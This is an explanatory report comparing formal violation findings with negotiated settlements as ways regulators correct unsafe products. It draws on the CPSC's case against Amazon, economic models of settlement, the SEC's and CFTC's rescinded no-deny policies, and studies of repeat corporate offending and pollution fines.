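# Formal Violation Findings and Negotiated Settlements as Ways to Correct Unsafe Technology

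## What the two enforcement routes are and how they can be compared

Governments correct unsafe products in two main ways. The first is a formal determination, which is an official decision by a regulator, an administrative judge or a court that a named company broke a named rule. The regulator can then order the company to recall, repair, redesign or withdraw the product. The second is a negotiated settlement, which ends or avoids a case in return for the company's promise to make such changes, usually with no finding or admission of a violation. Either route can lead to corrective action, meaning a change that removes or reduces the danger.

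Regulators have long used both routes against makers of household goods and cars, and in competition cases. More recently they have also taken action against frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is an empirical question which route changes a product sooner, reveals more to the public and produces a more lasting change. The question is harder to answer than it seems, partly because a single case can involve both routes.

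### From first report to appeal

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for most household goods, fought one such case against Amazon. These cases begin when the agency learns of a hazard from hospitals, consumers or the company. The company must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product is dangerous. If the information is unclear, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the compilation of US agency rules, normally allows the company ten days to investigate first.

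A company can settle at this early stage through the Fast Track programme. It stops selling the product immediately and recalls it, and the recall plan must be ready to start within 20 working days, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*. In exchange for this speed, CPSC staff make no "preliminary determination" that the product has a hazardous defect.

Otherwise staff investigate, make their preliminary determination (a staff assessment, not a ruling) and negotiate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the stages of this process in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020): opening a case, evaluating the evidence, negotiating a corrective action plan, monitoring the plan and closing the case. None of these stages is a hearing. Negotiation is the usual route. It produced 131 voluntary corrective actions in product defect cases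 from 2016 to 2019, whereas CPSC had brought only six cases for mandatory recalls since 2010. During the investigation, either side can propose a consent order, a settlement that the agency issues as an order.

If the talks fail, the commissioners can vote to issue a formal charge, called a complaint, as they did against Amazon on 14 July 2021. The complaint concerned faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution and children's sleepwear that broke flammability standards. Outside sellers had sold more than 400,000 of these items through a programme in which Amazon stores and ships the goods. CPSC wanted Amazon to accept legal responsibility for recalling them. Amazon answered that it was an intermediary and not legally a "distributor".

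Settlement negotiations can continue after the charge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Settlements* rule, any party to a CPSC hearing may submit a settlement offer to the presiding official. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive practices and competition, is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreement* (2022) section, its ordinary consent procedure is unavailable once it has issued a complaint, except under one special provision.

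Amazon did not settle, and an administrative law judge, who hears such cases within the agency, ruled that the company was a distributor and had to act. Both sides appealed to the commissioners, who unanimously issued the agency's formal determination on 29 July 2024. It left the remedy open and required Amazon to submit proposals. The final order, issued in January 2025, required Amazon to notify buyers and the public, refund anyone who proved that they had destroyed or disposed of an item, and file monthly progress reports for five years, according to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*.

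Amazon sued two months later, but a settlement was still possible. The idea came up in December 2025, and the judge gave the parties until April to keep talking, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026). On 25 November 2026, however, CPSC announced that a federal court in Maryland had granted it summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and dismissed Amazon's challenge.

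A formal case can also end with neither a finding nor an agreement. CPSC spent years trying to force Leachco to recall an infant lounger. In March 2026 the agency, which by then had only one commissioner, vacated an administrative judge's decision and dismissed its own complaint without ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism*.

### The legal forms

The word "settlement" covers documents of very different strength. Legal scholar Andrew Jennings's *Follow-up Enforcement* (2021) uses it for any negotiated end to an enforcement action, including agreements under which prosecutors hold back charges. Some settlements need a judge's approval, as in criminal proceedings and civil cases that an agency files in court. The forms below come mainly from CPSC's rules, the FTC's overview of its own powers (2025) and *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council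 of the European Union, 2003), which governs EU competition cases.

| Form | Does it record a violation? | Who must approve it? | What can follow a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal determination with an order | Yes | The agency's commissioners, after a hearing; courts can review it | FTC: a civil penalty for each violation. EU: daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Consent order | Usually no; the company accepts the agency's jurisdiction and waives review | The commissioners, after 15 days (CPSC) or normally 30 days (FTC) for public objections or comments | Penalties for breaking the order itself |
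| Commitment decision | No; it concludes that grounds for action no longer exist | The European Commission, after at least a month for comments | A fine of up to 10% of yearly turnover, daily payments or a reopened case |
| Voluntary corrective action plan | No; the company may add a denial | CPSC; the gravest hazards need a vote of the commissioners | No penalty for breaking the plan itself; CPSC can start a formal case |
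| Undertaking | Usually no | The regulator or court that accepts it | Only what the law or the court attaches to it |
| Interim measure | No final finding | The European Commission; in the US, usually a court | EU: a fine of up to 10% of yearly turnover. US: contempt of court |

(EU competition law uses "undertaking" in another sense, for the company itself.)

CPSC relies mostly on the weakest of these forms. A voluntary plan has "no legally binding effect" under the agency's rule, and some commissioners tried to change this in 2013. In *Joint Statement of Chairman Tenenbaum*, the then chairman complained that staff spent considerable time on agreements the agency could not enforce, and blamed the agency's regulation, not the statute. CPSC's *Voluntary Remedial Actions and Guidelines for Voluntary Recall Notices* (2013) lists a proposed rule but no final one, and the 2019 edition of the rule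 kept the old wording.

Still, "voluntary" overstates how free the company is. If it refuses, CPSC can file a complaint or warn the public on its own in a press release. GAO counted four such releases in about a year from October 2019, after two in the rest of the decade. One commissioner worried that the agency could use them to embarrass a firm or gain leverage in negotiations. Once a company has agreed on a recall with CPSC, federal law also forbids anyone to sell the product, and that ban is enforceable even though the company's promise to repair or refund may not be.

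Formal cases take time, so agencies can seek interim measures before a case ends. The European Commission can order them if the evidence at first sight supports an infringement (a prima facie finding) and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. CPSC can ask a federal court to halt distribution of a product that it has reason to believe is a substantial hazard. GAO noted that unless CPSC takes a separate step like this, the product stays on the market while the agency pursues a mandatory recall.

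A consent order and a litigated order can put the same duties on a company but may affect other companies differently. Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the company punished, and general deterrence is its effect on others who learn of it. A well-publicised settlement can do some of both. But if the FTC rules in a contested case that a practice is unfair or deceptive and issues a final order, it can also seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. A consent order doesn't give the agency this power because it contains no such ruling. The agency typically proves that a company knew by showing that it sent the company the ruling or a synopsis.

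### Speed, visibility and compliance

The Amazon case was quick or very slow, depending on which outcome is timed. A comparison of the two routes should measure the time from the first notice of the danger to the first change in the product or its sale, to the legal outcome, and to verification of the remedy. Amazon told ConsumerAffairs that it "swiftly notified customers" and refunded them when CPSC first raised the problem, about three years before the final order. Even counting only from the complaint, the legal finding took three years, the remedy order three and a half, and the court's ruling more than five. Verification takes longer still, since the order provides for five years of progress reports.

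Comparing published averages requires the same care. Of the 131 cases that GAO analysed, 78 took more than three months to reach a preliminary determination, and six took more than a year. CPSC's target for the next step, an accepted corrective action, was another 90 business days. Most mandatory recall cases took more than a year to finish, and one took almost seven years. Negotiation is faster by these figures, but a litigated case has often been through a failed negotiation first, and timing it from the first notice counts those months as part of the formal route.

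Visibility means what the regulator publishes about the facts, the fault and the remedy. Regulators publish little at the start of either route. FTC investigations are generally non-public before a complaint, and CPSC does not routinely release companies' hazard reports before the preliminary determination. At the end of either route, regulators usually disclose the remedy. CPSC, for instance, publishes any settlement it provisionally accepts, and its *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgement, etc.; The Clorox Company* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register in January 2026. The routes differ more in what they reveal about facts and fault. Before the European Commission finds an infringement, it must hear the company on its objections and give it access to the file. For a commitment decision, the Council of the European Union requires only a "concise summary of the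 case" and the main content of the commitments, on which outsiders can comment. Outsiders can see what the company will do, but the decision does not settle whether the original suspicion was right.

Compliance also has several parts: whether the company made the promised change, whether the change lasted, and whether it reduced harm. CPSC has relied on a single measure, the correction rate, which is the share of recalled units that were refunded, replaced or repaired. GAO pointed out that people lower this rate when they throw away a cheap product after hearing of a recall, even though the hazard is gone. The underlying records are also incomplete. Among recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61 percent of firms had filed their required monthly reports more than three-quarters of the time.

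Nobody can know at the time of a settlement whether the company will break the law again. Jennings argues that later monitoring often misses new violations, and that enforcers tend to prioritize new cases over enforcing old settlements. A company with no recorded violations may therefore simply not have been checked. A strict order with years of reporting could also reveal more breaches than a loose plan, even if the companies behaved equally well.

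### Why settled and fought cases are hard to compare

Suppose 100 companies each sell a product with a defect. Sixty need an easy fix, such as a new label, and 40 need a costly redesign. Whatever the regulator does, companies complete 90 percent of the easy fixes and 50 percent of the redesigns. Companies that need an easy fix mostly settle, while those that need a redesign mostly fight the case and lose.

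| | Settled | Fought and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, fixed | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| Hard problem, fixed | 5 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| All companies, fixed | 50 of 60 (83%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The route makes no difference in this invented world. Settling looks much better in the bottom row only because the cases that settle differ from the cases that are fought, a distortion called the selection effect. Comparing easy cases with easy cases and hard cases with hard ones would remove it here, but real records seldom include a rating of how hard a fix was.

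Regulators sort cases this way. CPSC generally keeps mandatory recalls for cases where voluntary action is insufficient, the hazard is particularly acute or the violation is egregious, according to GAO. A Canadian official described a similar practice in testimony on openparliament.ca: the regulator negotiates with parties that agree to comply, and may pursue a notice of violation, including a penalty, against those unwilling to negotiate. However, this bias can also make the formal route look more effective than it is. Emails and refunds were not hard for Amazon to provide, but it was contesting its legal status as a distributor. A company that litigates over such a question might comply fully once a court has answered it.

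Timing is a separate problem. Amazon sent messages and account credits years before the formal determination and outside any settlement. The commissioners judged these steps inadequate. According to Consumer Reports' account of the ruling, the public also needed a warning because buyers might have given away or resold the products, and the credits did not encourage anyone to return or destroy them. Amazon had therefore made a partial change before it was ordered to make a fuller one, and only the order clearly belongs to the formal route.

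A company that changes its product after a charge but before a finding may fear the finding, want a milder settlement, worry about private lawsuits, or have planned the change anyway. The date of the change is not enough to show which reason applied. Crediting the change to either route would require knowing what similar companies did when they faced no charge, or a charge unlikely to lead to a finding. The same difficulty arises in the case over Tesla's "Autopilot" driver-assistance system.

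## What theory predicts about settling and about proving a violation

Whether a case settles depends on what each side expects to happen if it does not. Economists have mostly studied settlement in private lawsuits, where a victim sues for money, but much of the reasoning also applies when a regulator demands a safer product.

### How each side decides

*Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) describes the basic model of settlement. A plaintiff will refuse any offer below the expected value of a trial, which is the award multiplied by the chance of winning, minus the plaintiff's trial costs. A defendant will refuse to pay more than the expected cost of a trial, which is the award multiplied by the chance of losing, plus the defendant's trial costs.

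Suppose the award would be $100,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70 percent chance of winning, and would spend $20,000 on the trial, will accept anything above $50,000. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 50 percent, and would spend $25,000, will pay up to $75,000. Any sum in between suits both sides better than a trial. But if the defendant thinks the plaintiff has only a 20 percent chance, its limit drops to $45,000 and no deal is possible. In general, a settlement can work only if:

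plaintiff's estimate of the award − defendant's estimate of the award ≤ both sides' trial costs added together

Each estimate is the award multiplied by the plaintiff's chance of winning. The two sides go to trial when they disagree about how strong the case is. A strong case alone does not lead to a trial, because a defendant who agrees that it is strong will pay more to settle. Such disagreement is one source of the selection effect, because contested cases tend to be those in which the two sides read the law or the facts differently, as Amazon and CPSC did over the word "distributor".

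A defendant that is still selling the product can gain from delay, which lowers the amount it will pay to settle. If a long case would let the company earn another $30,000 before it had to stop, the most it would pay falls from $75,000 to $45,000, and the settlement in the first example is no longer possible. An interim measure that halts sales removes this incentive to prolong the case.

A formal determination can have the opposite effect, because it may cost the company more than the remedy alone. Injured customers might use the finding in their own lawsuits instead of having to prove the violation themselves. Suppose this would cost the company another $60,000. If it has a 50 percent chance of losing, the most it would pay to settle rises from $75,000 to $105,000. Even the company that saw only a 20 percent chance of losing would now pay up to $57,000, enough for a settlement. Part of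 that payment is for avoiding a finding. A regulator that wants the finding as a precedent can ask for more to give it up, or refuse to settle.

Fear of a finding can lead a company to settle even when the case against it is weak. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron, and the conviction drove the firm into bankruptcy. According to Matthew Turk's *Regulation by Settlement* (2017), companies then became more reluctant to risk a trial, however strong or weak the case against them. The government also worried about the harm to innocent employees and shareholders, so both sides had more reason to settle.

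### Milder sanctions, but more cases

Settlements may weaken deterrence because settling costs the defendant less than losing at trial. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, shows that they can also strengthen it, because some victims would never sue if they had to go to trial.

In one of his examples, an accident does $100,000 of harm and the two sides settle for $90,000. Potential injurers who expect to pay that amount take enough care to keep the chance of an accident at 2.4 percent. If the law banned settlements, injurers would expect a trial to cost them $140,000, including their own legal costs, and would reduce the chance to 1.9 percent. This assumes that victims can prepare a case for $25,000. If preparation cost $75,000, victims would lose money by going to trial, since they would receive only $70,000 after trial costs.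 A ban on settlements would then mean that nobody sued and injurers took no care, so the chance of an accident would be 50 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if settlements were allowed.

The sizes of these effects depend on the numbers Shavell chose, and he assumes that victims always win at trial. He also assumes that neither side cares about deterring others, which is a poor description of a regulator. Still, a regulator with few lawyers faces a similar choice. It should compare a settlement with what it would actually do without one, which may be nothing.

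### A worked example of speed against strength

In a hypothetical case, an unsafe product does 2 units of harm a month and would stay in use for 60 months, doing 120 units in all. The regulator can settle at month 10 for a change that removes 60 percent of the harm, with a 70 percent chance that the company complies. Or it can bring a formal case with an 80 percent chance of a complete fix.

| Route | Harm before the outcome | Expected harm afterwards | Total |
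|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 120 |
| Settlement at month 10 | 20 | 58 | 78 |
| Formal case ending at month 24 | 48 | 14.4 | 62.4 |
| Formal case ending at month 40 | 80 | 8 | 88 |

At the time of the settlement, 100 units of harm are still to come. The settlement is expected to reduce that by 42 percent (60 percent × 70 percent), leaving 58 units. Adding the 20 units that occur before the settlement brings total harm to 78. A formal case that ends at month *T* leads to total harm of 24 + 1.6*T* units, which equals 78 when *T* is 33.75. The formal route therefore leads to less harm if it finishes before about month 34.

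Settlement loses its advantage if negotiations take too long. A settlement at month 22 results in about as much harm as a formal ruling at month 40. An interim measure can also make the formal route the better one. If a temporary order halved the harm from month 10 until the ruling at month 40, total harm on the formal route would fall from 88 units to 58.

These figures count only the harm from one company's product. They leave out general deterrence, the value of a precedent and compensation for people already hurt, which Shavell lists among the social benefits that private parties tend to ignore when deciding whether to sue. Any of these could change which route does better. The slow formal case results in 10 more units of harm than the settlement, so the two would be equal if the finding prevented 10 units of harm from other companies' products. Compensation could favour either route,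 since a settlement may pay victims sooner while a finding may help them win more.

### Fiss's case against settlement

In *Against Settlement* (1984), Yale law professor Owen Fiss rejected the idea that settlement is just a cheaper way to reach the result of a trial. He compared settlement to plea bargaining and wrote that consent "is often coerced". The poorer side may be unable to gather the information it needs to predict the outcome, need money immediately, or be unable to pay for a long case. The richer side can exploit this by lowering its offer.

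Fiss was thinking of people such as injured workers who sue large corporations. He described the government's dispute with the telephone company AT&T as one between rough equals, so this objection applies less directly to regulators. An agency short of lawyers could still be weaker than a very large company.

He also asked who has the authority to consent for the public. The US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had negotiated a court-approved settlement to address racial discrimination in Birmingham, Alabama. In March 1984 it announced that it would support white employees challenging the affirmative action policy that the settlement had introduced. An agency can also reverse itself in a formal case, as CPSC did when it dismissed its own complaint against Leachco.

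Fiss also objected that settlements make long-lasting remedies harder to adjust and enforce. If a company later asks a judge to relax a settlement, the judge has no findings about the original danger to compare with present conditions. Meat-packing companies settled in 1920, and in 1960 a judge had to reconstruct what the original danger had been. Fiss argued that courts also hesitate to punish breaches of an agreement that rests only on consent. One court would not hold New York's governor in contempt when the legislature refused to fund a committee that oversaw such a settlement. This worry is greatest for settlements that depend on a judge's willingness to enforce them, and smaller for a regulator's consent order, which can carry its own penalties.

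Fiss argued that courts exist to interpret and apply public law as well as to resolve disputes. When the parties settle, the court loses the chance to interpret and apply the law. If Amazon had settled with CPSC in 2021, it might have sent the same notices and refunds sooner, but the agency would not have ruled in that case on whether Amazon was a distributor.

Samuel Issacharoff and Robert Klonoff (2009), in *The Public Value of Settlement*, replied that Fiss's picture of weak plaintiffs was out of date. Large plaintiffs' law firms could by then afford long cases against big companies, and settlements had compensated many people. One example was a $1.045 billion settlement in 2003 over hip and knee replacements made by Sulzer Orthopedics. This is good evidence that settlements can compensate people, but weaker evidence that they can correct products, because the company had already recalled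 the implants in 2000 and 2001.

### Making rules through settlements

Regulators can also use settlements to set policy for a whole industry. Turk describes how US agencies did this in finance, including in cases over foreign bribery and benchmark-rate manipulation. An agency would settle with several firms in quick succession, often for very large sums and based on a new reading of the law. Other firms then treated the terms as rules, although the settlements did not legally bind them.

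To make a rule, a US agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and defend the final version in court if someone challenges it. It negotiates settlements in private, and courts review many of them lightly or not at all, so it can use them to adopt a bold new policy with little scrutiny. A firm may have good reasons to accept a doubtful legal theory in a settlement, such as fear of a violation finding, but its competitors then have to deal with that theory too.

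Turk thinks many of the rule-of-law objections to regulating by settlement are misplaced, and he does not conclude that agencies should stop doing it. He argues that settlements let regulators keep up with changing markets and with firms that adapt to existing rules. The drawbacks he identifies are unclear legal standards and a risk of uncoordinated or overly aggressive enforcement. He prefers more oversight from within the executive branch to closer review by judges. The trade-off is especially sharp for a new technology, because a settlement may give companies the earliest sign of what a regulator expects, but no court has tested whether the law requires it.

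### Settling without admitting or denying

The public learns even less about fault if a company can settle and then say that it did nothing wrong. From 1972 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tried to prevent this with an arrangement called "neither admit nor deny". It generally let defendants settle without admitting its allegations, but when it imposed a sanction, they had to promise not to deny the allegations in public.

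Bloomberg Government's *SEC 'Gag Rule' Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* explains that the promise still let a defendant deny the allegations in other legal proceedings, including civil suits. This suited companies facing private lawsuits, which could accept the sanction, avoid a contested finding and keep their defences against injured investors.

Critics argued that the clause violated the right to free speech. Two federal appeals courts upheld the policy, although two judges on a third court questioned it. The SEC dropped the policy in May 2026. In *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the agency wrote that it knew of no case it had tried to reopen after a defendant broke the promise. It added that most federal agencies had no such rule, that social media made public denials harder to define and that the change would let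 it settle with people who refused to sign the clause. The SEC will not enforce promises defendants have already made. It can still settle without an admission or negotiate for one.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, announced on 3 June 2026 that it was dropping its own no-deny policy, according to Orrick's *CFTC rescinds 'no-deny' policy for enforcement settlements* (2026). The agency had originally defended the policy by saying that its settlement orders contained uncontested findings. It had thought it inappropriate to make such findings against someone who still denied the misconduct, according to the CFTC (2026) notice.

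The constitutional question remains open. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the SEC policy on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The challenger, Thomas Powell, had paid a $75,000 penalty over oil and gas investments. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rejects bid to review SEC's rescinded 'gag rule'* reported his lawyers' warning that a future SEC could bring the rule back overnight.

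For now, these two agencies' settlements may leave the public with the regulator's accusation and the company's denial, which makes a formal determination more valuable as a source of information about fault. Under the old clause, however, the company only stayed silent, and its silence did not prove the allegations.

### Persuasion backed by sanctions

The best-known theory in favour of negotiation comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators start at the base with advice and persuasion. If a company does not cooperate, they move up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal charges and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. If the company begins to cooperate, they move back down. Most cases should end near the base, but only because companies believe the regulator can and will impose the harsher penalties.

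Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls in the 1940s, had a similar rule of thumb. He thought that 20 percent of those regulated would always comply, 5 percent would try to evade the rules, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as they expected the evaders to be caught. *Building Better Compliance*, a *Texas Law Review* article, notes that Bowles did not base these numbers on systematic research. It suggests that resistance is probably more common where violations are hard to detect and compliance is expensive. The article also cites a study of company pollution in which the largest reductions, of 80 to 90 percent for some discharges, came from regulation rather than community pressure.

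The bargaining model leads to the same conclusion about threats. In Shavell's 2026 version, a victim who would lose money by going to trial gets no settlement, because the defendant knows that the victim will not go to trial. A regulator that never litigates could end up in the same position. CPSC seldom brings cases for mandatory recalls, so its bargaining power may depend more on its ability to warn the public than on the prospect of a formal order. On this view, formal determinations contribute to the settlements that follow them, so persuasion alone does not explain those settlements.

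Settlements also save staff time, which the SEC gives as a reason to settle, along with a faster and more certain result. In the worked example, the settlement prevents 42 units of harm and the faster formal case prevents 57.6. If the staff needed for that formal case could instead negotiate three such settlements, they would prevent 126 units. This assumes the other companies would settle on equally good terms without seeing anyone lose a formal case.

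A settlement can include changes that a regulator could not easily impose. Jennings notes that enforcers have less power to require reforms inside a company without its agreement. When the clothing company Ralph Lauren resolved a foreign bribery case with the SEC in 2013, for example, the agreement listed a new anticorruption policy in eight languages, closer checks on outside agents and in-person training for some employees. Settlements have less of an advantage over courts, since federal judges can order reforms when they sentence a convicted company. A company can also write policies and hold training sessions without changing how it behaves.

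### What remains undecided when a case settles

That possibility is central to Jennings's argument in *Follow-up Enforcement*. An enforcement action may aim to punish a company, compensate victims, take away illegal profits, deter other companies and prevent repeat offences. By the day of settlement, the enforcer has done all it can through the case to meet each aim except the last.

Enforcers nevertheless tend to reduce the penalty in return for promised reforms that seem likely to work, and the company keeps the reduction even if the reforms fail. In theory the enforcer can withdraw the reduction after a breach, but it may need internal approval and must respect the company's contractual and procedural rights. Often its only option is a severe one, reviving the original case, which could cause the harm to employees and shareholders that the settlement was meant to avoid. Jennings cites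 an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which only seven of 38 companies that faced new criminal enforcement after such agreements suffered consequences for breaching them.

He proposes giving credit only for demonstrated results. The enforcer and the company would set an objective, the company would try reforms and adjust them, and the enforcer would assess whether the reforms had worked before reducing the penalty. If this raised the chance of compliance in the worked example from 70 to 90 percent, total harm after a settlement would fall from 78 units to 66. A formal case would then have to finish by about month 26, instead of month 34, to result in less harm than the settlement.

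Jennings draws mainly on prosecutors and the SEC, and suggests the problem may be worse for generalist enforcers than for expert regulators. A product regulator can sometimes test a redesigned product directly, which is easier than measuring whether a company's culture has changed. A formal determination also leaves uncertainty, because the regulator may lose or the company may disobey the order. The 80 percent chance of a complete fix in the worked example accounts for both risks.

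### Predictions that data can test

If companies make concessions to avoid findings, those that expect many private lawsuits should settle more often and accept more demanding remedies than similar companies that expect few. If persuasion depends on sanctions, settlement terms should weaken after a regulator loses staff, legal powers or an important case. A regulator that keeps settling but gets smaller product changes each year would fit that pattern.

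Some observers had argued that defendants comply more often with orders they agreed to. In a footnote, Fiss suggested that this was because such orders require less of them. If he was right, the difference in compliance should shrink or vanish when researchers compare equally burdensome orders. If it remains, consent may itself improve compliance.

The theories differ on how other companies will respond. Fiss's argument implies that they should respond more to a finding than to a settlement, because they can learn from it what the law requires. Turk's account implies that a series of large settlements can change an industry without a finding. Researchers can test this by checking whether competitors change their products after findings and after settlements, and whether they do so only when the case receives publicity.

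After its 2026 rule change, the SEC expects to settle with defendants who would previously have refused, so its settlement rate should rise if the old clause was an obstacle. If Jennings is right, companies that receive credit in advance should reoffend more often than comparable companies that must show results first. The worked example implies that settlements will reduce harm most where formal cases take years longer and companies keep their promises, so the dates and compliance records are the most useful data to collect.

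## Statistical studies of compliance after sanctions and settlements

The best way to compare formal findings with settlements would be to take companies with similar violations, randomly choose which of them could settle, and follow them all for several years. Regulators do not assign cases this way, so researchers have to study existing cases. Most have compared harsher with softer enforcement, such as fines with warnings, or strict regulators with cooperative ones. These comparisons provide only indirect evidence about the choice between a settlement and a formal finding, because a settlement can include a large fine and a formal finding can come without one.

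In corporate crime, it is difficult to compare convictions at trial directly with settlements, partly because companies seldom take a case through trial. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, report that only 12 corporations lost a criminal trial in the United States from 2006 to 2019, too few for a useful statistical comparison with settled cases. Researchers can, however, compare settlements that include a conviction with settlements that do not.

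### Settlements with and without a conviction

A company that settles with US prosecutors by pleading guilty is convicted of a crime. A company can avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement or a non-prosecution agreement if it keeps its promises during a probation period. Prosecutors file a deferred prosecution agreement in court, where a judge must approve it, while a non-prosecution agreement does not involve a court. Walmart signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2019 over violations of the US foreign bribery law. It agreed to pay $137 million, and estimated that internal investigations and better compliance systems cost it more than $900 million.

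*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compared 127 of these agreements with 85 guilty pleas, all by US public companies between 2001 and 2018. This comes close to comparing settlements with formal determinations, because a guilty plea leads to a conviction and the agreements avoid one. But companies negotiate both, so the study cannot show how a company behaves after losing a contested case.

The statistical tests cover 2003 to 2018 and measure how each company's yearly likelihood of misconduct changed after its first settlement. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares these changes between the two groups. It removes the effects of fixed differences between companies and of trends that affected all of them in the same year. The results below are in percentage points.

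| Later misconduct | Original crime | Change after agreement without conviction | Change after guilty plea | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime prosecuted by the Justice Department | All | −14 | +2 | 0.04 |
| | Financial only | −18 | −21 | 0.89 |
| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | All | −8 | 0 | 0.12 |
| | Financial only | −10 | +8 | below 0.01 |
| Violation of federal, state or local regulations | All | +7 | 0 | 0.12 |
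| | Financial only | +9 | +15 | 0.31 |
| Serious correction of financial statements | All | +3 | +6 | 0.31 |
| | Financial only | +8 | +10 | 0.44 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both kinds of settlement had the same effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Only two of the eight comparisons meet that standard, and in both, agreements without a conviction had the better results.

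The difference in new crimes between companies that pleaded guilty and those that settled without a conviction disappears when the comparison is limited to companies that had committed financial crimes. The estimate for guilty pleas in that group is very imprecise, since only 18 of the 111 financial cases ended in one. Even so, the overall difference may have more to do with the kind of crime than with the kind of settlement, because guilty pleas were much more common in environmental cases (30 of 34). The result for accounting misconduct is stronger, because it is clearest among companies with similar original crimes.

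Shirley also concludes that companies without a conviction were more likely to break regulations later than those that pleaded guilty. The table gives little support for this, because the difference is not statistically significant and the increase among financial cases was larger after guilty pleas. The database of regulatory violations also does not record when the misconduct happened, so Shirley assumes that it took place two years before each case ended.

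One possible reason for the better results is that agreements without a conviction usually require a company to reform itself. Of the 127 agreements, 88 required a new or improved compliance programme, 36 an independent monitor and 19 a compliance overseer. But Shirley found no significant extra reduction in repeat crime from any of these terms. Shirley also cites Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies had fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was in place and more after the monitor left. This fits Jennings's concern that enforcers reward promised reforms before they know whether the reforms will last.

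The short follow-up period is another weakness. Punishment came an average of two to four years after the misconduct ended, but the data run for only about two years after the most recent settlements, so some later crimes will be missing from both groups.

Shirley cites a 2013 study by Markoff, who examined companies convicted from 2001 to 2010 and found none that the conviction had put out of business. Arthur Andersen's collapse had raised fears of that outcome. If convictions rarely put companies out of business, prosecutors have less reason to avoid them, although a convicted company can still lose licences and government contracts.

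### Counting repeat offenders

Critics of these agreements often point to companies that sign one and then break the law again. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) argues that the agreements do not prevent reoffending, and that most companies that avoided prosecution despite several criminal enforcement actions were large multinationals. A list of repeat offenders is not enough to test the critics' argument, because it does not show how often similar companies reoffend after a conviction. In earlier descriptive studies, most repeat offenders had settled without a conviction, but Shirley's analysis, which accounts for differences between companies, found less repeat crime after such settlements.

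Lund and Sarin studied repeat offending more broadly and did not compare settlements with findings. They counted a public company as a repeat offender if prosecutors had brought more than one case against it between 2001 and 2018. Repeat offending rose steeply over the period. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders. Their fines were on average twice as big in dollars, but tiny relative to their assets or number of employees. The researchers suggest that fines of this size do not deter large companies.

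Company size could also produce this pattern, even if deterrence did not differ. Suppose every division of every company has a 1 percent chance of committing a crime each year. A company with five divisions would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one crime, and a company with 50 divisions about a 39 percent chance. The larger company would reoffend far more often even though its divisions were no worse. If courts based the fine on what one division had done, it would also be small relative to the larger company's total assets.

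Lund and Sarin also looked for signs of wrongdoing that do not depend on prosecutors. They found increases in three kinds of reports:

- reports by financial institutions of suspicious activity involving insiders, from 2012 to 2019
- consumer complaints about most financial products, from late 2014 to 2019
- tips from whistleblowers to the SEC, from 2011 to 2018

Prosecutors signed 101 agreements without a conviction in 2015, about ten times as many as in 2005. But banks may have become more careful about reporting, and consumers and whistleblowers may have learned where to complain and what reward they could earn. The researchers acknowledge these possibilities and point out that complaints about mortgages fell after July 2016, which would be surprising if growing awareness explained everything.

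Even a real increase in crime would not show that settlements caused it. *Building Better Compliance*, a response to their article, separates what a regulator does, how companies behave and what happens as a result. A year without enforcement actions could mean that every company obeyed the law or that none did. Crime could also rise under a policy that works, if it would have risen more without the policy.

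### Fines and other formal actions against polluters

Data on water pollution are better, because US factories have to measure their own discharges and report them every month, so researchers can see many violations that no regulator acted on. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used these reports to follow 217 large pulp and paper mills and compare the effect of fines with that of formal actions without a fine. The actions without a fine included both consent orders and orders that regulators imposed without consent, so the study did not test findings against settlements.

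From 1988 to 1996 the mills reported 423 violations of their limits on organic waste and suspended solids. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and took 44 formal actions without a fine. In the year after a fine, the likelihood of a violation fell by about 64 percent across all mills in the state. Including the extra effect on the fined mill increased the statewide drop only to 67 percent, because the other mills responded almost as strongly. The statewide effect shrank to about 27 percent in the second year. Formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect in either year.

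Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect, almost all of which was general deterrence, to the regulator's reputation. A mill does not know how likely it is to be fined for a violation, so it watches what happens to other mills in its state. A fine anywhere in the state raises its estimate, and a series of unpunished violations lowers it.

Studies that compare punished companies with unpunished ones can miss a penalty's effect on the unpunished ones. If fining one mill makes other mills almost as careful, comparing them will make the fine look almost useless. The same could happen in comparisons of formal determinations and settlements. If a finding against one company makes its competitors more careful, including those that settled, their records will look similar and the comparison will miss the improvement the finding caused.

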